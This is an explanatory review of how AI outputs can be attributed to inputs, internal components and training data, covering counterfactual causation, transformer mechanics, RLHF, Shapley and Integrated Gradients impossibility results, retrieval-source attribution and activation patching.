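# Whether AI outputs can be traced to inputs, internal components and training signals

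## What is being traced, and how transformers, human-feedback training and fuzzy logic work

In artificial intelligence research, attribution means assigning all or part of a system's output to something that helped produce it. This can be an input the system received, a component inside it (anything from one artificial neuron to a whole layer) or a training signal that shaped it, such as an example text or a reward. Developers need attributions to repair faults. Regulators may want them when an automated answer does harm, and writers whose work was used in training want them for credit or payment.

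Different companies' models write stories about a man called Elias, a harmless oddity that needs explaining. Asked only to "write a story", Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote about Elias, who had kept a lighthouse for forty years. Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories for *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* by giving five near-identical requests to four models, built by Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and the Allen Institute for AI. Just over half of the stories contained a lighthouse, 26.5% contained the name Elias, and 88.3% contained at least one of eleven stock words.

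None of the three words in the prompt has anything to do with the sea. Deleting "story" would presumably change the answer altogether, so that word helps explain why the model wrote a story, but not why the story has a lighthouse in it rather than a railway station. Hamilton and Mimno did not look inside any of the four models, so their work doesn't show which parts of a model were responsible for the lighthouse.

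The training signals behind these words can be investigated because the Allen Institute publishes the training data of its model, OLMo 3. "Elias" occurs 2.7 times per million words in contemporary novels, 52.7 times in the fiction within OLMo 3's post-training data (the material that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant), and 2,428 times in the generated stories. Only 3,053 of the 78,958 post-training stories contain any of the eleven words, but the proportion rises from 3.0% in the first stage, which uses example answers, to 8.0% in a stage that uses preferred and rejected answers and 10.9% in the final stage of reinforcement learning. This is a reason to suspect the later stages, but it is only a correlation, because nobody retrained the model without the 3,053 stories to check whether "Elias" disappeared.

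### Cause as a counterfactual effect

That missing experiment would test for a cause in the sense most researchers in this field use. The idea goes back to David Hume in 1748, and the philosopher David Lewis gave it a modern form in 1973: an event E depends causally on an event C if E would happen given C and would not happen without C. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, observes that research on the insides of neural networks mostly takes this theory for granted. For quantities that come in degrees, the counterfactual effect of a candidate cause is a difference, with everything else held fixed:

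effect of C = (output with C in place) − (output with C removed or altered)

The output has to be a number for this to work, usually the probability of a particular word or the gap between the scores of two words. The choice of number can change the result. In the lighthouse example, the word "story" may have a huge effect on the probability of getting fiction but almost none on the probability of "lighthouse" once the model is writing fiction.

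Removing part of an input or a model also requires choosing a replacement. To see how a model picks between "is" and "are", a researcher can swap "The manager" for "The managers" and keep the rest of the sentence the same. For an internal component, the options include setting its activity to zero, to its average, or to the value it took on another input. Mueller considers zero hard to justify in most cases, and the average can mislead as well. If the joint activity of two neurons always falls on a circle, their average is the circle's centre, a state the model never enters. A counterfactual effect is therefore always relative to the replacement, and two careful studies of the same component can produce different numbers because they used different replacements.

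One rival to the counterfactual theory of causation equates causes with regular correlations, which lets in false positives. Another looks for a conserved quantity that passes from cause to effect, which is hard to identify in a transformer. Mueller stays with counterfactuals for a practical reason. A researcher with access to a neural network can run the same computation twice with one value changed, whereas a doctor cannot both treat and not treat the same patient. This seems right for inputs and components, but the advantage is smaller for training signals because the second run is a whole new training run.

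### Two switches

Two lamps, each with two switches, show where the definition causes trouble. The AND lamp lights only when both of its switches are on, and the OR lamp lights when at least one is.

| Setting | AND lamp | OR lamp |
|---|---|---|
| Both switches on | lit | lit |
| A turned off, B left on | dark | lit |
| B turned off, A left on | dark | lit |
| Both turned off | dark | dark |
| From both off, A turned on | dark | lit |

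When both switches are on, each switch in the AND lamp has a counterfactual effect of 1, the whole of the light, so the two effects add up to 2 although the total light is only 1. These switches are joint causes because neither can light the lamp alone. In the OR lamp, each switch has an effect of 0, so the effects add up to 0 although the lamp is lit. These switches are redundant causes because either can light the lamp alone. Counterfactual effects are therefore not shares of an output. Dividing an output into shares requires a further rule, such as the Shapley value, which averages each switch's effect over combinations of switches and gives each switch half in both lamps.

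Philosophers and computer scientists have argued for decades over two versions of a forest fire. In *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015), an arsonist drops a match and lightning strikes a tree. In one version the forest burns only if both happen, and in the other either is enough. Under the but-for test, the match caused the fire only if the fire would not have happened without it. *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013) calls this perhaps the most widely used test of causation in tort cases. When either the match or the lightning is enough, the test implies that neither the arsonist nor the lightning caused the fire.

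Hardly anyone accepts that verdict, but the proposed fixes give different answers. Under the original definition by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, the match is a cause because the fire would depend on it if the lightning had not struck, and the lightning is a cause for the same reason. Halpern's modified definition treats the pair as a single cause, and *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026) calculates that this gives each member a responsibility of one half. *What caused what?* (2017) objects that this reverses the correct logic. On its account, the pair is the cause when both are needed, but when either is enough, the cause is one or the other, with no fact about which. Because there is no agreed answer, a claim that some input "caused" an output is incomplete unless it states the test used.

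The last row of the table shows a test that partly solves this problem. Starting from darkness, turning on A lights the OR lamp but not the AND lamp, whereas turning A off affects only the AND lamp. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) applies the same logic to a small circuit (a set of connected components that produces one behaviour). Disrupting parts of a working run finds both inputs of an AND but misses both inputs of an OR, while restoring parts of a disrupted run finds the OR inputs but misses the AND inputs. Researchers who only disrupt components will therefore predictably overlook redundancy.

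Real networks raise two further complications. First, a backup cause may have no effect until the main one fails. If two children throw rocks at a bottle and the first rock to arrive breaks it, stopping that rock would not have saved the bottle, because the second was on its way. Second, effects do not always carry along a chain. In an example Mueller borrows from the philosopher Ned Hall, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and so survives. The boulder caused the ducking and the ducking caused the survival, but it would be odd to say that the boulder caused the survival. Likewise, one neuron in a network can strongly affect a second, and the second can strongly affect the output, while the first has almost no effect on the output.

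### How a transformer turns a prompt into an answer

Nearly all current chatbots are transformers, a neural-network architecture introduced in 2017. The model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, often dozens, each with an attention step followed by a feed-forward step.

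Attention moves information between positions in the text. An attention head, one of several that work in parallel within a layer, computes from the current token's vector a "query" q, and from the vector of each available token j a "key" k_j and a "value" v_j. It then works out

weight on token j = exp(q·k_j / √d) divided by the sum of the same expression over all available tokens

where d is the length of the key vectors. The weights lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, and the head's result is the average of the values, weighted accordingly. In a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", heads of this kind can carry information about "Mary" forward to the last position, where the model has to predict the next word. The feed-forward step works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a simple non-linear function and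 multiplies by another matrix.

In each layer, both steps add their results to the vector instead of overwriting it, and researchers call this running total the residual stream, as *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* explains. After the last layer, the model usually rescales the total, then multiplies it by an output matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary, as Oliver's Notes' *Logit Lens & Tuned Lens* describes. A final formula turns the scores into probabilities. The software draws one token, appends it to the text and runs the computation again.

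The network computes a set of probabilities, and the visible answer is one draw from them, so it usually makes more sense to explain why "lighthouse" was likely than why it was drawn on a particular occasion. Each drawn token also becomes an input for the next pass, so once the model has written "lighthouse", its own earlier output is part of the explanation for "keeper". The components add to a shared total, but measuring only how much each one added misses its indirect effects through changes in what later layers compute.

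Mueller wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous redundant causes in a large language model, and expected that several causes of one effect would mostly add up, which would make AND and OR patterns rare. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for these patterns in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, using sentences like the one about Mary and John. They drew the model as a graph of attention heads and feed-forward layers, joined by connections that carry information, and sorted the connections into AND, OR and additive groups. They then cut either one or two connections into the same component, thirty times per component, and measured how much the output probabilities changed. Cutting one AND connection had about as much effect as cutting two, while cutting a single OR connection had very little. For additive connections,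 two cuts had markedly more effect than one.

Part of this result follows from how the connections were sorted, since a connection went into the OR group when restoring it mattered and removing it did not. It is more informative that OR connections came almost exclusively from components that do the same job, while AND connections typically came from components that do different jobs. Mueller's expectation also holds up reasonably well, because the additive groups contributed considerably more to the output than the other two. Redundancy inside transformers therefore looks real but not dominant.

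### What human feedback leaves behind

A transformer's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that fill its matrices. Initial training sets them by having the model predict the next token across a vast body of text. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts them afterwards. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, describe two steps. People first compare pairs of answers and pick the better one, and developers train a separate reward model on those choices so that it can score any text. The usual formula links the scores r to the choices like this:

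probability that people prefer answer A to answer B = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

A one-point lead corresponds to a preference of about 73%. In the second step, the language model produces answers, which researchers call rollouts. The reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Some skip the reward model and use direct preference optimisation, which adjusts the language model directly from the preferred and rejected answers. This is the stage in which 8.0% of OLMo 3's stories contained the lighthouse vocabulary.

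After training, the developer ships the language model without the reward model. RLHF has slightly changed many of the model's weights, which take part in everything the model does, so there is no separate RLHF layer that a researcher could open or switch off. Evidence about the role of feedback has to come from the comparisons, the reward model, the rollouts or copies of the model saved before and after RLHF. Lambert and colleagues note that developers have historically neither released reward models nor evaluated them rigorously, which leaves outsiders with little to study. A reward can also affect behavior beyond where the developer applied it. In OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), a reward for one optional personality also increased mentions of goblins in answers that did not use that personality.

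RLHF affects a model's outputs by changing its weights, including those of the attention heads. The attention heads and RLHF are therefore joint causes of an output, as in the AND lamp example, and asking which of the two produced it is a badly formed question. Splitting the credit 60 to 40 would be meaningless without a rule for dividing it.

### Fuzzy rules

Fuzzy logic is neither an architecture nor a training procedure. It is a formalism for writing rules with vague terms in them, and it grew out of a 1965 paper by Lotfi Zadeh on sets to which things belong by degrees. A room at 26 °C might be "warm" to degree 0.6 and "hot" to degree 0.2. A fuzzy system combines such membership degrees through if-then rules. Suppose that a fan controller has two:

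- if the room is warm, run the fan at 40% of full speed;
- if the room is hot and humid, run it at 90%.

Suppose also that the air is "humid" to degree 0.5. The firing strength of a rule is the degree, from 0 to 1, to which the situation satisfies its conditions. For the first rule that is 0.6. For the second, a common convention takes the lower of the two degrees, which gives 0.2. In one widely used design the output is then the average of the rules' conclusions, weighted by firing strength:

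(0.6 × 40 + 0.2 × 90) / (0.6 + 0.2) = 52.5%

A designer can see everything the system computed, including exactly which rules fired and how strongly, but must still choose how to measure a rule's contribution. The second rule's term in the weighted average accounts for 22.5 of the 52.5 points. Deleting the rule, however, slows the fan only to 40%, a counterfactual effect of 12.5 points, because the remaining rule then determines the whole average. Lowering the humidity reading from 0.5 to 0.3 changes nothing, because "hot" is still the lower of the two degrees.

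Mainstream chatbots contain no fuzzy rules. Their attention weights are a little like membership degrees, since both run from 0 to 1, but attention weights must sum to 1 and nobody assigned them a meaning, whereas the designer of a fuzzy system decides what a category such as "warm" covers. Some researchers combine language models with fuzzy logic in hybrid systems, in which separately specified parts, such as a neural network and a rule base, jointly produce the output. *Fuzzy logic in large language models* (2026) reviews 70 studies that combine the two. Forty of them use fuzzy rule-based systems, and only three build fuzzy logic into attention.

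### Sources that support an answer and sources that caused it

Many chatbots now attach links to their answers, but a linked page may support an answer without being where it came from. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of attribution. A corroborative source supports the answer, while a contributive source strongly influenced the model to produce it. In the paper's example, the question is "What is the diameter of the moon?" and the answer is 3,475 kilometres. An astronomy page that gives this figure corroborates the answer even if somebody wrote the page after the model had finished training, in which case it cannot have contributed to what the model learned.

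Corroboration and contribution require different scoring functions. Given a piece of the answer z, a candidate source s and a scoring function v, the attributions are all the pairs (z, s) for which v(z, s) reaches some cutoff. For corroboration, v can test whether the text of s implies z, without involving the model. For contribution, v has to involve the model and a counterfactual. Methods that estimate the influence of training texts sometimes flag passages whose content is irrelevant to the answer. Such a passage might have contributed to the answer without corroborating it, so it would be useless as a footnote.

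In July 2026 Creative Commons' *Attribution in the Age of AI* applied the distinction to current products. When a chatbot retrieves web pages and cites passages from them, the citation lets a reader check the claim but does not show that the cited page produced the answer. A system could draw on several sources, some retrieved and some absorbed in training, and list only one. Retrieved pages are easy to test because they are inputs, so a researcher can withhold one, run the model again and compare the answers. A page absorbed in training is much harder to withhold. Even for retrieved pages, testing each passage separately can take hundreds of reruns for a single answer, so most methods approximate the process.

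### The same three techniques

Separate research communities study how outputs depend on inputs, training data and components, each with its own vocabulary. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* that these communities largely apply the same techniques to different objects, namely perturbation, gradients and linear approximation. Perturbation means changing something and observing the output. A gradient is the slope of the output, or of the model's error, with respect to some quantity, and it predicts the effect of a small change without anyone having to make it. A linear approximation replaces the model with a weighted sum that behaves similarly and treats the weights as scores.

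| | Inputs | Training data | Components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | Cover part of an image with grey | Leave out one example and retrain | Replace one component's activity during a run |
| Gradients | Slope of the output for each pixel or word | Estimate, from slopes, the effect of leaving an example out | Estimate, from slopes, the effect of replacing a component's activity |
| Linear approximation | Fit a sum to outputs with inputs switched on and off | Fit a sum to models trained on different subsets | Fit a sum to outputs with different components removed |

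Zhang and colleagues concede that the scheme leaves out some methods, and they discuss the view that the three fields do better apart, since each has its own goals and standards of comparison. That view is reasonable up to a point, but the best argument for treating the fields together may be that doing so predicts shared failures. Removing one item at a time fails when there is a spare copy, whether that copy is a repeated word in the prompt, a duplicate training example or a backup attention head. Gradients do no better. In the analysis by Chen and colleagues, the gradient-based method for finding important connections recovered none of the OR connections when it looked for the effects of removal.

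Linear approximations fail in a different way. A weighted sum fitted to all four switch settings gives each switch a weight of 0.5 for both the AND lamp and the OR lamp. Only the constant term differs, so the weights alone cannot distinguish joint causes from redundant ones.

The three kinds of attribution differ most in how much computation they need. Changing an input or a component means running the model once more. Changing the training data means training a model again, and testing every combination of n examples would take 2^n training runs, or 1,024 for ten examples. For Elias, one could retrain OLMo 3 once without the 3,053 suspect stories, though even that single run would take a lot of computation. Finding out which of the stories mattered would take thousands of runs. Attribution scores also vary with the random choices made along the way, as Zhang and colleagues point out, so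 even the group experiment would need several repeats before a drop in lighthouses meant much.

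## Proofs about dividing an output among its inputs

Shapley values and Integrated Gradients are two especially common rules for dividing an output into shares when counterfactual effects do not add up to it, as with the two lamps. Lloyd Shapley proposed Shapley values in game theory in 1953 to split a coalition's winnings among its members. Integrated Gradients is a 2017 method designed for neural networks. Several theorems limit what can be concluded from scores like these, but the theorems' practical importance depends heavily on their assumptions.

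### Shapley values and Integrated Gradients

Suppose a model has n inputs, and let v(S) be its average output when the inputs in a set S keep their actual values and the others vary. The Shapley value of input j is

φ_j = sum, over every set S without j, of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with j) − v(S) ]

This amounts to putting the inputs in place one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging the change in output when j goes in. The popular SHAP method applies the formula to machine-learning models. It leaves open how the inputs not yet in place should vary. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) describes two common choices. If a loan applicant's high income is in place, the applicant's debts can vary as they do among high earners or as they do in the whole population. The two choices can produce different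 scores for the same model.

Integrated Gradients starts from a baseline x′, such as an all-black image, and moves to the actual input x in a straight line, changing all the inputs together:

φ_j = (x_j − x′_j) × ∫₀¹ (slope of f with respect to input j, at the point x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

Both methods are complete and linear, as *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) uses those terms. A method is complete if its scores add up to the output minus the average output on the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each input, every input gets the score that its own function would get alone. Both properties seem like minimum requirements for a fair division.

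To apply both methods to the lamps, we write 0 for off and 1 for on. The AND lamp is then the function ab, and the OR lamp is a + b − ab. The baseline has both switches off, and the actual input has both on.

| | AND lamp | OR lamp |
|---|---|---|
| Change when A goes on first | 0 | 1 |
| Change when A goes on second | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley value of A | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Slope for A at point α on the line | α | 1 − α |
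| Integrated Gradients score of A | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Switch B gets the same scores by symmetry. Any complete method that treats interchangeable inputs alike must give these scores, because it has to divide the light's change from 0 to 1 equally between the two switches. Yet turning A off darkens one lamp and leaves the other lit, and someone who sees only the scores cannot tell which will happen.

### The same score for opposite behaviour

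Bilodeau and colleagues proved that the problem extends far beyond switches. In their setting, a user wants to know how the output responds when one input moves by up to δ in either direction and the rest stay put. The user has two hypotheses, say that the output rises with the input or that it falls, and must choose between them from the attribution scores alone. Specificity is the probability of keeping the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the second is true, each for the least favourable model. For every complete and linear method, and every way of reading its scores,

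specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

A test that ignores the model and rejects the first hypothesis at random with probability τ has specificity 1 − τ and sensitivity τ, so random guessing reaches this limit.

The theorem assumes that the baseline puts some weight on values outside the small range the user is asking about, as an all-black image normally does. It also assumes that the class of possible models is "moderately rich", meaning it includes functions that behave in either of the hypothesised ways inside the range and continue in straight-line pieces outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this second condition, but purely linear models do not, and most attribution methods work properly on linear models.

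A loan model that depends only on income illustrates why the theorem holds. By completeness, income's score is the output at the applicant's actual income minus the output at the baseline, regardless of the outputs in between. If two models both give 0.6 to an applicant on £40,000 and 0.2 to a baseline applicant with no income, income scores 0.4 in both. But at £40,000 the output may be rising with income in one model and falling in the other, so a small pay rise would help the applicant under the first and hurt under the second. The general proof likewise fixes the function's behaviour near the applicant and changes the function further away until the score reaches any chosen value, so any score is compatible with any local behaviour.

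Bilodeau and colleagues give two pieces of evidence that the problem is not limited to worst-case functions that training would rarely produce. For a family of simple curves, axⁿ − x with a drawn from a bell curve, they prove that under a suitable baseline the sign of the score disagrees with the direction of the slope between 25% and 50% of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and tested whether the scores could be used to infer if raising an input would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the input. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data, though not on images, so much of the error seems to come from comparing inputs with a distant baseline.

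A study of cancer trials concluded from Shapley values near zero that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the trial's survival measure. This does not follow in general, because an input can have a Shapley value of zero and still change the output.

Plain gradients avoid the theorem when the question concerns a small enough change, but they have a related weakness. Günther and colleagues call an explanation informative if it narrows the possible functions to a set measurably less complex than the set compatible with the prediction alone. A gradient at one point is uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, because its slope could change sharply right next to that point. Shapley values are uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth. Gradients become informative when slopes and curvature are small, and Shapley values become informative when the trees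 are shallow. A developer could also vouch that an explanation holds throughout a neighbourhood and not just at one point.

*Attention Mechanisms Don’t Learn Additive Models* proves that transformers cannot represent the linear or additive functions that many attribution methods use to approximate the model. Transformers are therefore unlikely to be simple in the sense that would make attribution easiest.

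### Rankings that change with retraining

A user might give up on exact scores and ask only which inputs matter more than others. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that this has limits too when inputs are correlated. They consider three properties of a ranking:

- it is faithful to a model if it puts j above k whenever j has the higher importance score in that model;
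- it is stable if it stays the same for every model that the training procedure might produce;
- it is complete if it decides every pair, which has nothing to do with the completeness of Shapley values.

No ranking can be faithful, stable and complete if the models have the Rashomon property, which means that for any two inputs j and k in a correlated group, one model relies more on j and another relies more on k. A complete ranking has to put one of the two first, say j. A stable ranking keeps that order for every model, including the one that relies more on k. But a faithful ranking has to put k first for that model, which is a contradiction.

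Equally accurate models can differ in which of two inputs they rely on more. Suppose the two inputs play symmetrical roles in the data and a model relies more on one of them. Swapping the inputs' places in the model produces another model that is exactly as accurate but relies more on the other input.

Real data are rarely that symmetrical, so Caraker and colleagues retrained models and counted how often two inputs swapped places in order of importance. In a breast-cancer dataset, two measures of tumour size with a correlation of 0.98 swapped in 48% of comparisons. Another pair, with a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance, swapped in only 2%. Across 77 public datasets, 68% had at least one correlated pair that swapped more than 10% of the time. In a simulation of loan refusals, 43.2% of 6,602 rejected applicants would have received a different main reason depending on which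 of 25 models the lender used. On real loans from Lending Club, however, no correlated pair was unstable. For a pair to be unstable, the inputs have to be about equally useful as well as correlated.

Caraker and colleagues formalised their work in Lean, a language that lets software check every step of a proof. The main theorem needs only the Rashomon property, while the wider framework of 305 theorems and lemmas uses 16 axioms. Formalising the work exposed two contradictions in the original axioms that informal review had missed. Lean cannot check whether a particular set of trained models has the Rashomon property, which has to be tested by experiment. It also did not catch a mistake in the paper's account of earlier work. The paper says Bilodeau's team proved that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, but Shapley values have both.

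For tracing one answer from one deployed model, stability is the obvious property to give up, because the model's weights are fixed and its ranking will not change until it is retrained. Caraker and colleagues accept this. They propose averaging the scores of 25 or more retrained models and reporting ties, which gives a stable ranking but describes the typical model rather than the deployed one. Their evidence on language models is also thin. They fine-tuned a small model, DistilBERT, five times and found that 14.5% of neighbouring word pairs often changed order, but they ranked the words by attention weights, which the theorem does not cover.

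### When the model's own words are inputs

A loan model makes one prediction per applicant, whereas a chatbot that writes 200 tokens makes 200, each with its own earlier tokens among the inputs. For a prompt x and an answer y₁ … y_T,

p(answer | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

It is therefore unclear what should count as an input. *The Attribution Contract* (Nguyen, 2026) gives the example of a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". The words "Le chien est" help the model predict "noir", since an adjective should follow them. But if the question is where the meaning of "noir" came from, the answer is "black". Integrated Gradients can support either answer, depending on whether words the model has already generated may receive a share. Nguyen proposes that every attribution should state the number it divides up, what it holds fixed,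 which output it explains, how the model generates text, and which inputs may receive a share.

Omitting them can lead to mistakes. Suppose a model summarises a document and includes a name the document never mentions. Integrated Gradients assigns most of the score to the words just before the name and little to the document, so a developer may conclude that the document had nothing to do with it. But the scores only cover the prediction of that one word, and the document may have influenced the words before it. Nguyen calls this mistake the self-attribution fallacy and recommends fixing the earlier words and dividing the score among the words of the document. That answers a clearer question, but it excludes any influence the document had through the earlier words.

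Attributions depend heavily on which inputs can receive a share and which output number is divided. Nguyen applied Integrated Gradients to a small open model, OLMoE, on 120 factual questions. On average, the model's own earlier words received 29% of the total attribution, the question 25%, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) 10%, and formatting tokens the remaining 36%. Excluding the model's own words from the division changed almost half of the five highest-scoring prompt tokens. Dividing a token's probability instead of its raw score had a similar effect.

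In this experiment the scores were not even complete. OLMoE sends each token through a few of its many "expert" blocks, and its choice of experts can jump on the way from the baseline to the actual input, which slopes do not capture. With 200 steps along the path, the median gap between the summed scores and the actual change in output was 47% of that change, and it fell to 17% when Nguyen froze the choice of experts. Yet in a test that deleted high-scoring tokens and measured how far the output fell, the rankings still beat random ones for 91% of the generated tokens. Bilodeau's theorem does not cover incomplete methods, but that is not a reason to prefer them. The result shows that scores can be useful for finding words that matter even when they fail as shares of an output.

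*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) tries to recover the indirect influence by tracing it from the final answer back through the generated text to the prompt. The paper tested this method against ones that score the prompt directly. The test deleted the sentences each method scored highly and checked whether the original answer became less likely. The indirect method did better in all 40 comparisons on two question-answering datasets, by 11% on average, and in all 40 on mathematics problems, by 16%. Much of a prompt's influence on a long answer evidently passes through the intermediate text.

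*Barriers to Counterfactual Credit Attribution for Autoregressive Models* (2026) gives proofs about systems that must credit a source in their context when the output depends on it. According to the summary by Paper Notes, a model can meet this standard perfectly for each next token and still fail it for the text it generates token by token. The work needed to add such credits to an existing model from outside grows at least exponentially with the length of the output.

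### Asking a narrower question

Bilodeau's theorem rules out complete and linear scores as a general guide to what would happen if an input changed. It does not stop anyone from changing the input and looking. Suppose the question is whether the output moves by at least ε at some point as one input rises by up to δ, and suppose the output can never change faster than L per unit of input. Bilodeau and colleagues show that a tester can try n random values in that range and report a dependence only if one of them moves the output. This procedure never raises a false alarm, and it detects a real dependence with probability

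1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

Testing with random trials works because an output whose rate of change is limited needs some room to change by ε, so each trial has a fair chance of landing where the change is visible. With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, five runs of the model give a 92% chance of detection. The number of runs needed rises exponentially with the number of inputs that may change together. For ten inputs, Bilodeau and colleagues put the number at roughly 20,000 for a chance of just over 90%. A prompt can contain thousands of tokens, so a tester needs a fairly specific suspicion about which ones matter before starting.

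Tests on language models mostly support this. In *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?*, Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024) used a planted cause, one put in deliberately so that the right answer is known. They gave six models lists of worked examples that fitted two rules, plus one example that fitted only one of them. For instance, "aa" becoming "aaaa" could mean adding two letters or doubling, but "vvv" becoming "vvvvv" can only mean adding two. Erasing the examples one at a time was generally the best way to find the decisive one. Integrated Gradients was the worst of the gradient-based methods on all six tasks, worse than simply using the size of the gradient. Gradient-based methods also tended to do worse on larger models.

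Erasure had an advantage, as Ye and colleagues acknowledge, because they built the tasks so that nobody could solve them without the decisive example. Yet on one task, erasure ranked that example first only 56% of the time for the model Gemma-2-2B. Without the example, the model defaulted to one rule, answering 98% of questions correctly when that rule was the right one and 0.5% when it was not. The example and the default were redundant causes, like the switches of the OR lamp, and erasing one input cannot reveal a second cause in the model's weights.

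*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) examined 60 real failures to find which inputs favoured the wrong token over the right one. Changing the highest-scoring inputs fixed all 60 when the scores came from layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output's score back through the network layer by layer. With scores from plain gradients, it fixed 58. This is good evidence that attribution can find a useful place to intervene, though a successful fix does not prove that the changed input was the only cause.

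Claims that one general-purpose method is more faithful than another deserve more suspicion. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) reports that its method beat all its rivals on Soft-NC and Soft-NS, and that Integrated Gradients often scored low or below zero on Soft-NS. But both measures keep or remove each word with a probability that depends on its attribution score. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) points out that a method with higher average scores keeps more of the text and can look more faithful for that reason alone. HETA also won a separate test with planted distractors, so it may really be more faithful, but the size of its lead on Soft-NC and Soft-NS is little evidence of how much.

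Retrieved web pages should be the easiest inputs to test. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) sets out the usual score for a passage i:

s_i = log p(answer | all passages) − log p(answer | all passages except i)

The paper then turns the scores into labels. A passage counts as a source if it has at least an average share of the positive scores. If no passage qualifies, the paper credits what the model learned in training. This rule would fail on duplicates, because two passages with the same fact can both score zero, and the fact is then credited to training even though it was in the input.

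Deletion did poorly in *Cited but Unused* (2026), which tested whether attribution methods could tell if a model had used a passage that it cited. Each method's score is the chance that it ranks a used passage above an unused one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Deleting one passage at a time scored between 0.541 and 0.667 across six models. ContextCite, which fits a weighted sum to the results of 64 random deletions, scored 0.507 on the one model tested. A method that contrasted individual tokens did considerably better. The paper's explanation is that deleting a passage removes support from every candidate answer at once, so it doesn't test how the model settled on one of them.

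*Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) calculates how many reruns are needed to approximate the separate effect of every passage at once, provided that the model's responses are sufficiently stable. Researchers can also do the reruns in advance and train the model on the results. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) trained models to state whether a suggestion in the prompt had influenced their answer, using labels from counterfactual tests. These models did far better than models merely asked to be careful, but still got about one response in six wrong. Of 50 false attributions, 48 credited information without which the model would have given the same answer.

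## Experiments that alter components inside a trained transformer

Changing a prompt can show which of its words affected the output, but not how the model processed them. Researchers who have a model's weights can also change a component partway through a run. In activation patching, they copy a component's activity from one run into another and measure the effect on the output. Attribution graphs map how large numbers of small components influence one another on a single prompt, and researchers then check parts of the map with similar interventions.

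### Activation patching

Suppose a model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and a researcher wants to know whether a particular attention head has anything to do with it. The researcher

1. runs the model on this prompt and saves the head's activity;
2. runs it on an altered prompt, with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas", for which the right answer is "Sacramento";
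3. runs the altered prompt again, but overwrites the head's activity with the activity saved from the first run.

In each run, the researcher records the score for "Austin" minus the score for "Sacramento". Say the normal run favours "Austin" by 4, the altered run gives −1 (a slight preference for "Sacramento"), and the patched run gives 2. The head then restores

(2 − (−1)) / (4 − (−1)) = 3/5 = 60%

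of the difference between the two prompts.

The 60% figure depends on the scale. If the two cities are the only possible answers, the same scores correspond to a probability for "Austin" of 98% in the normal run, 27% in the altered run and 88% in the patched run, so the head restores 86% on the probability scale. As with the lamp switches, the effects of different heads need not add up. A second head might restore 70%, so the 60% can't be read as the first head's share of the answer. Patching in the other direction, from the altered run into the normal one, may also give a different figure.

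A high figure shows that the head carries information that distinguishes the Dallas prompt from the Oakland prompt, but this could be the city, the state or the capital. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a methods paper from Anthropic, adds that patching generally doesn't produce interpretable weights for the connections between components, and that each head or layer does many unrelated jobs. Individual neurons are little better, because a model seems to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so a typical neuron responds to a mixture of them.

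### Building an attribution graph

To build an attribution graph, researchers therefore start by replacing the neurons with units that are easier to interpret. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) used transcoders, which are separate networks trained to approximate a feed-forward layer's output from the same input. A transcoder has far more units than the layer has neurons, but only a few are active at a time. These units are called features, and researchers label each one by looking at the texts that activate it most and the words it makes more likely.

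Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one. Training minimises

(actual feed-forward outputs − imitated outputs)², summed over layers, + a penalty for active features

Their largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, of which 88 were active on an average token. The one for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, had 30 million, with 235 active. The imitation error was about 11.5% for the research model and 21.7% for Haiku.

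These errors add up when the transcoder replaces the real feed-forward layers. The resulting "replacement model" produced the same next token as the 18-layer model on 50% of test prompts. The sample was selective, since Ameisen and colleagues kept only prompts that the original model completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence. Even so, a model that matches the original half the time is a poor basis for explaining a particular answer.

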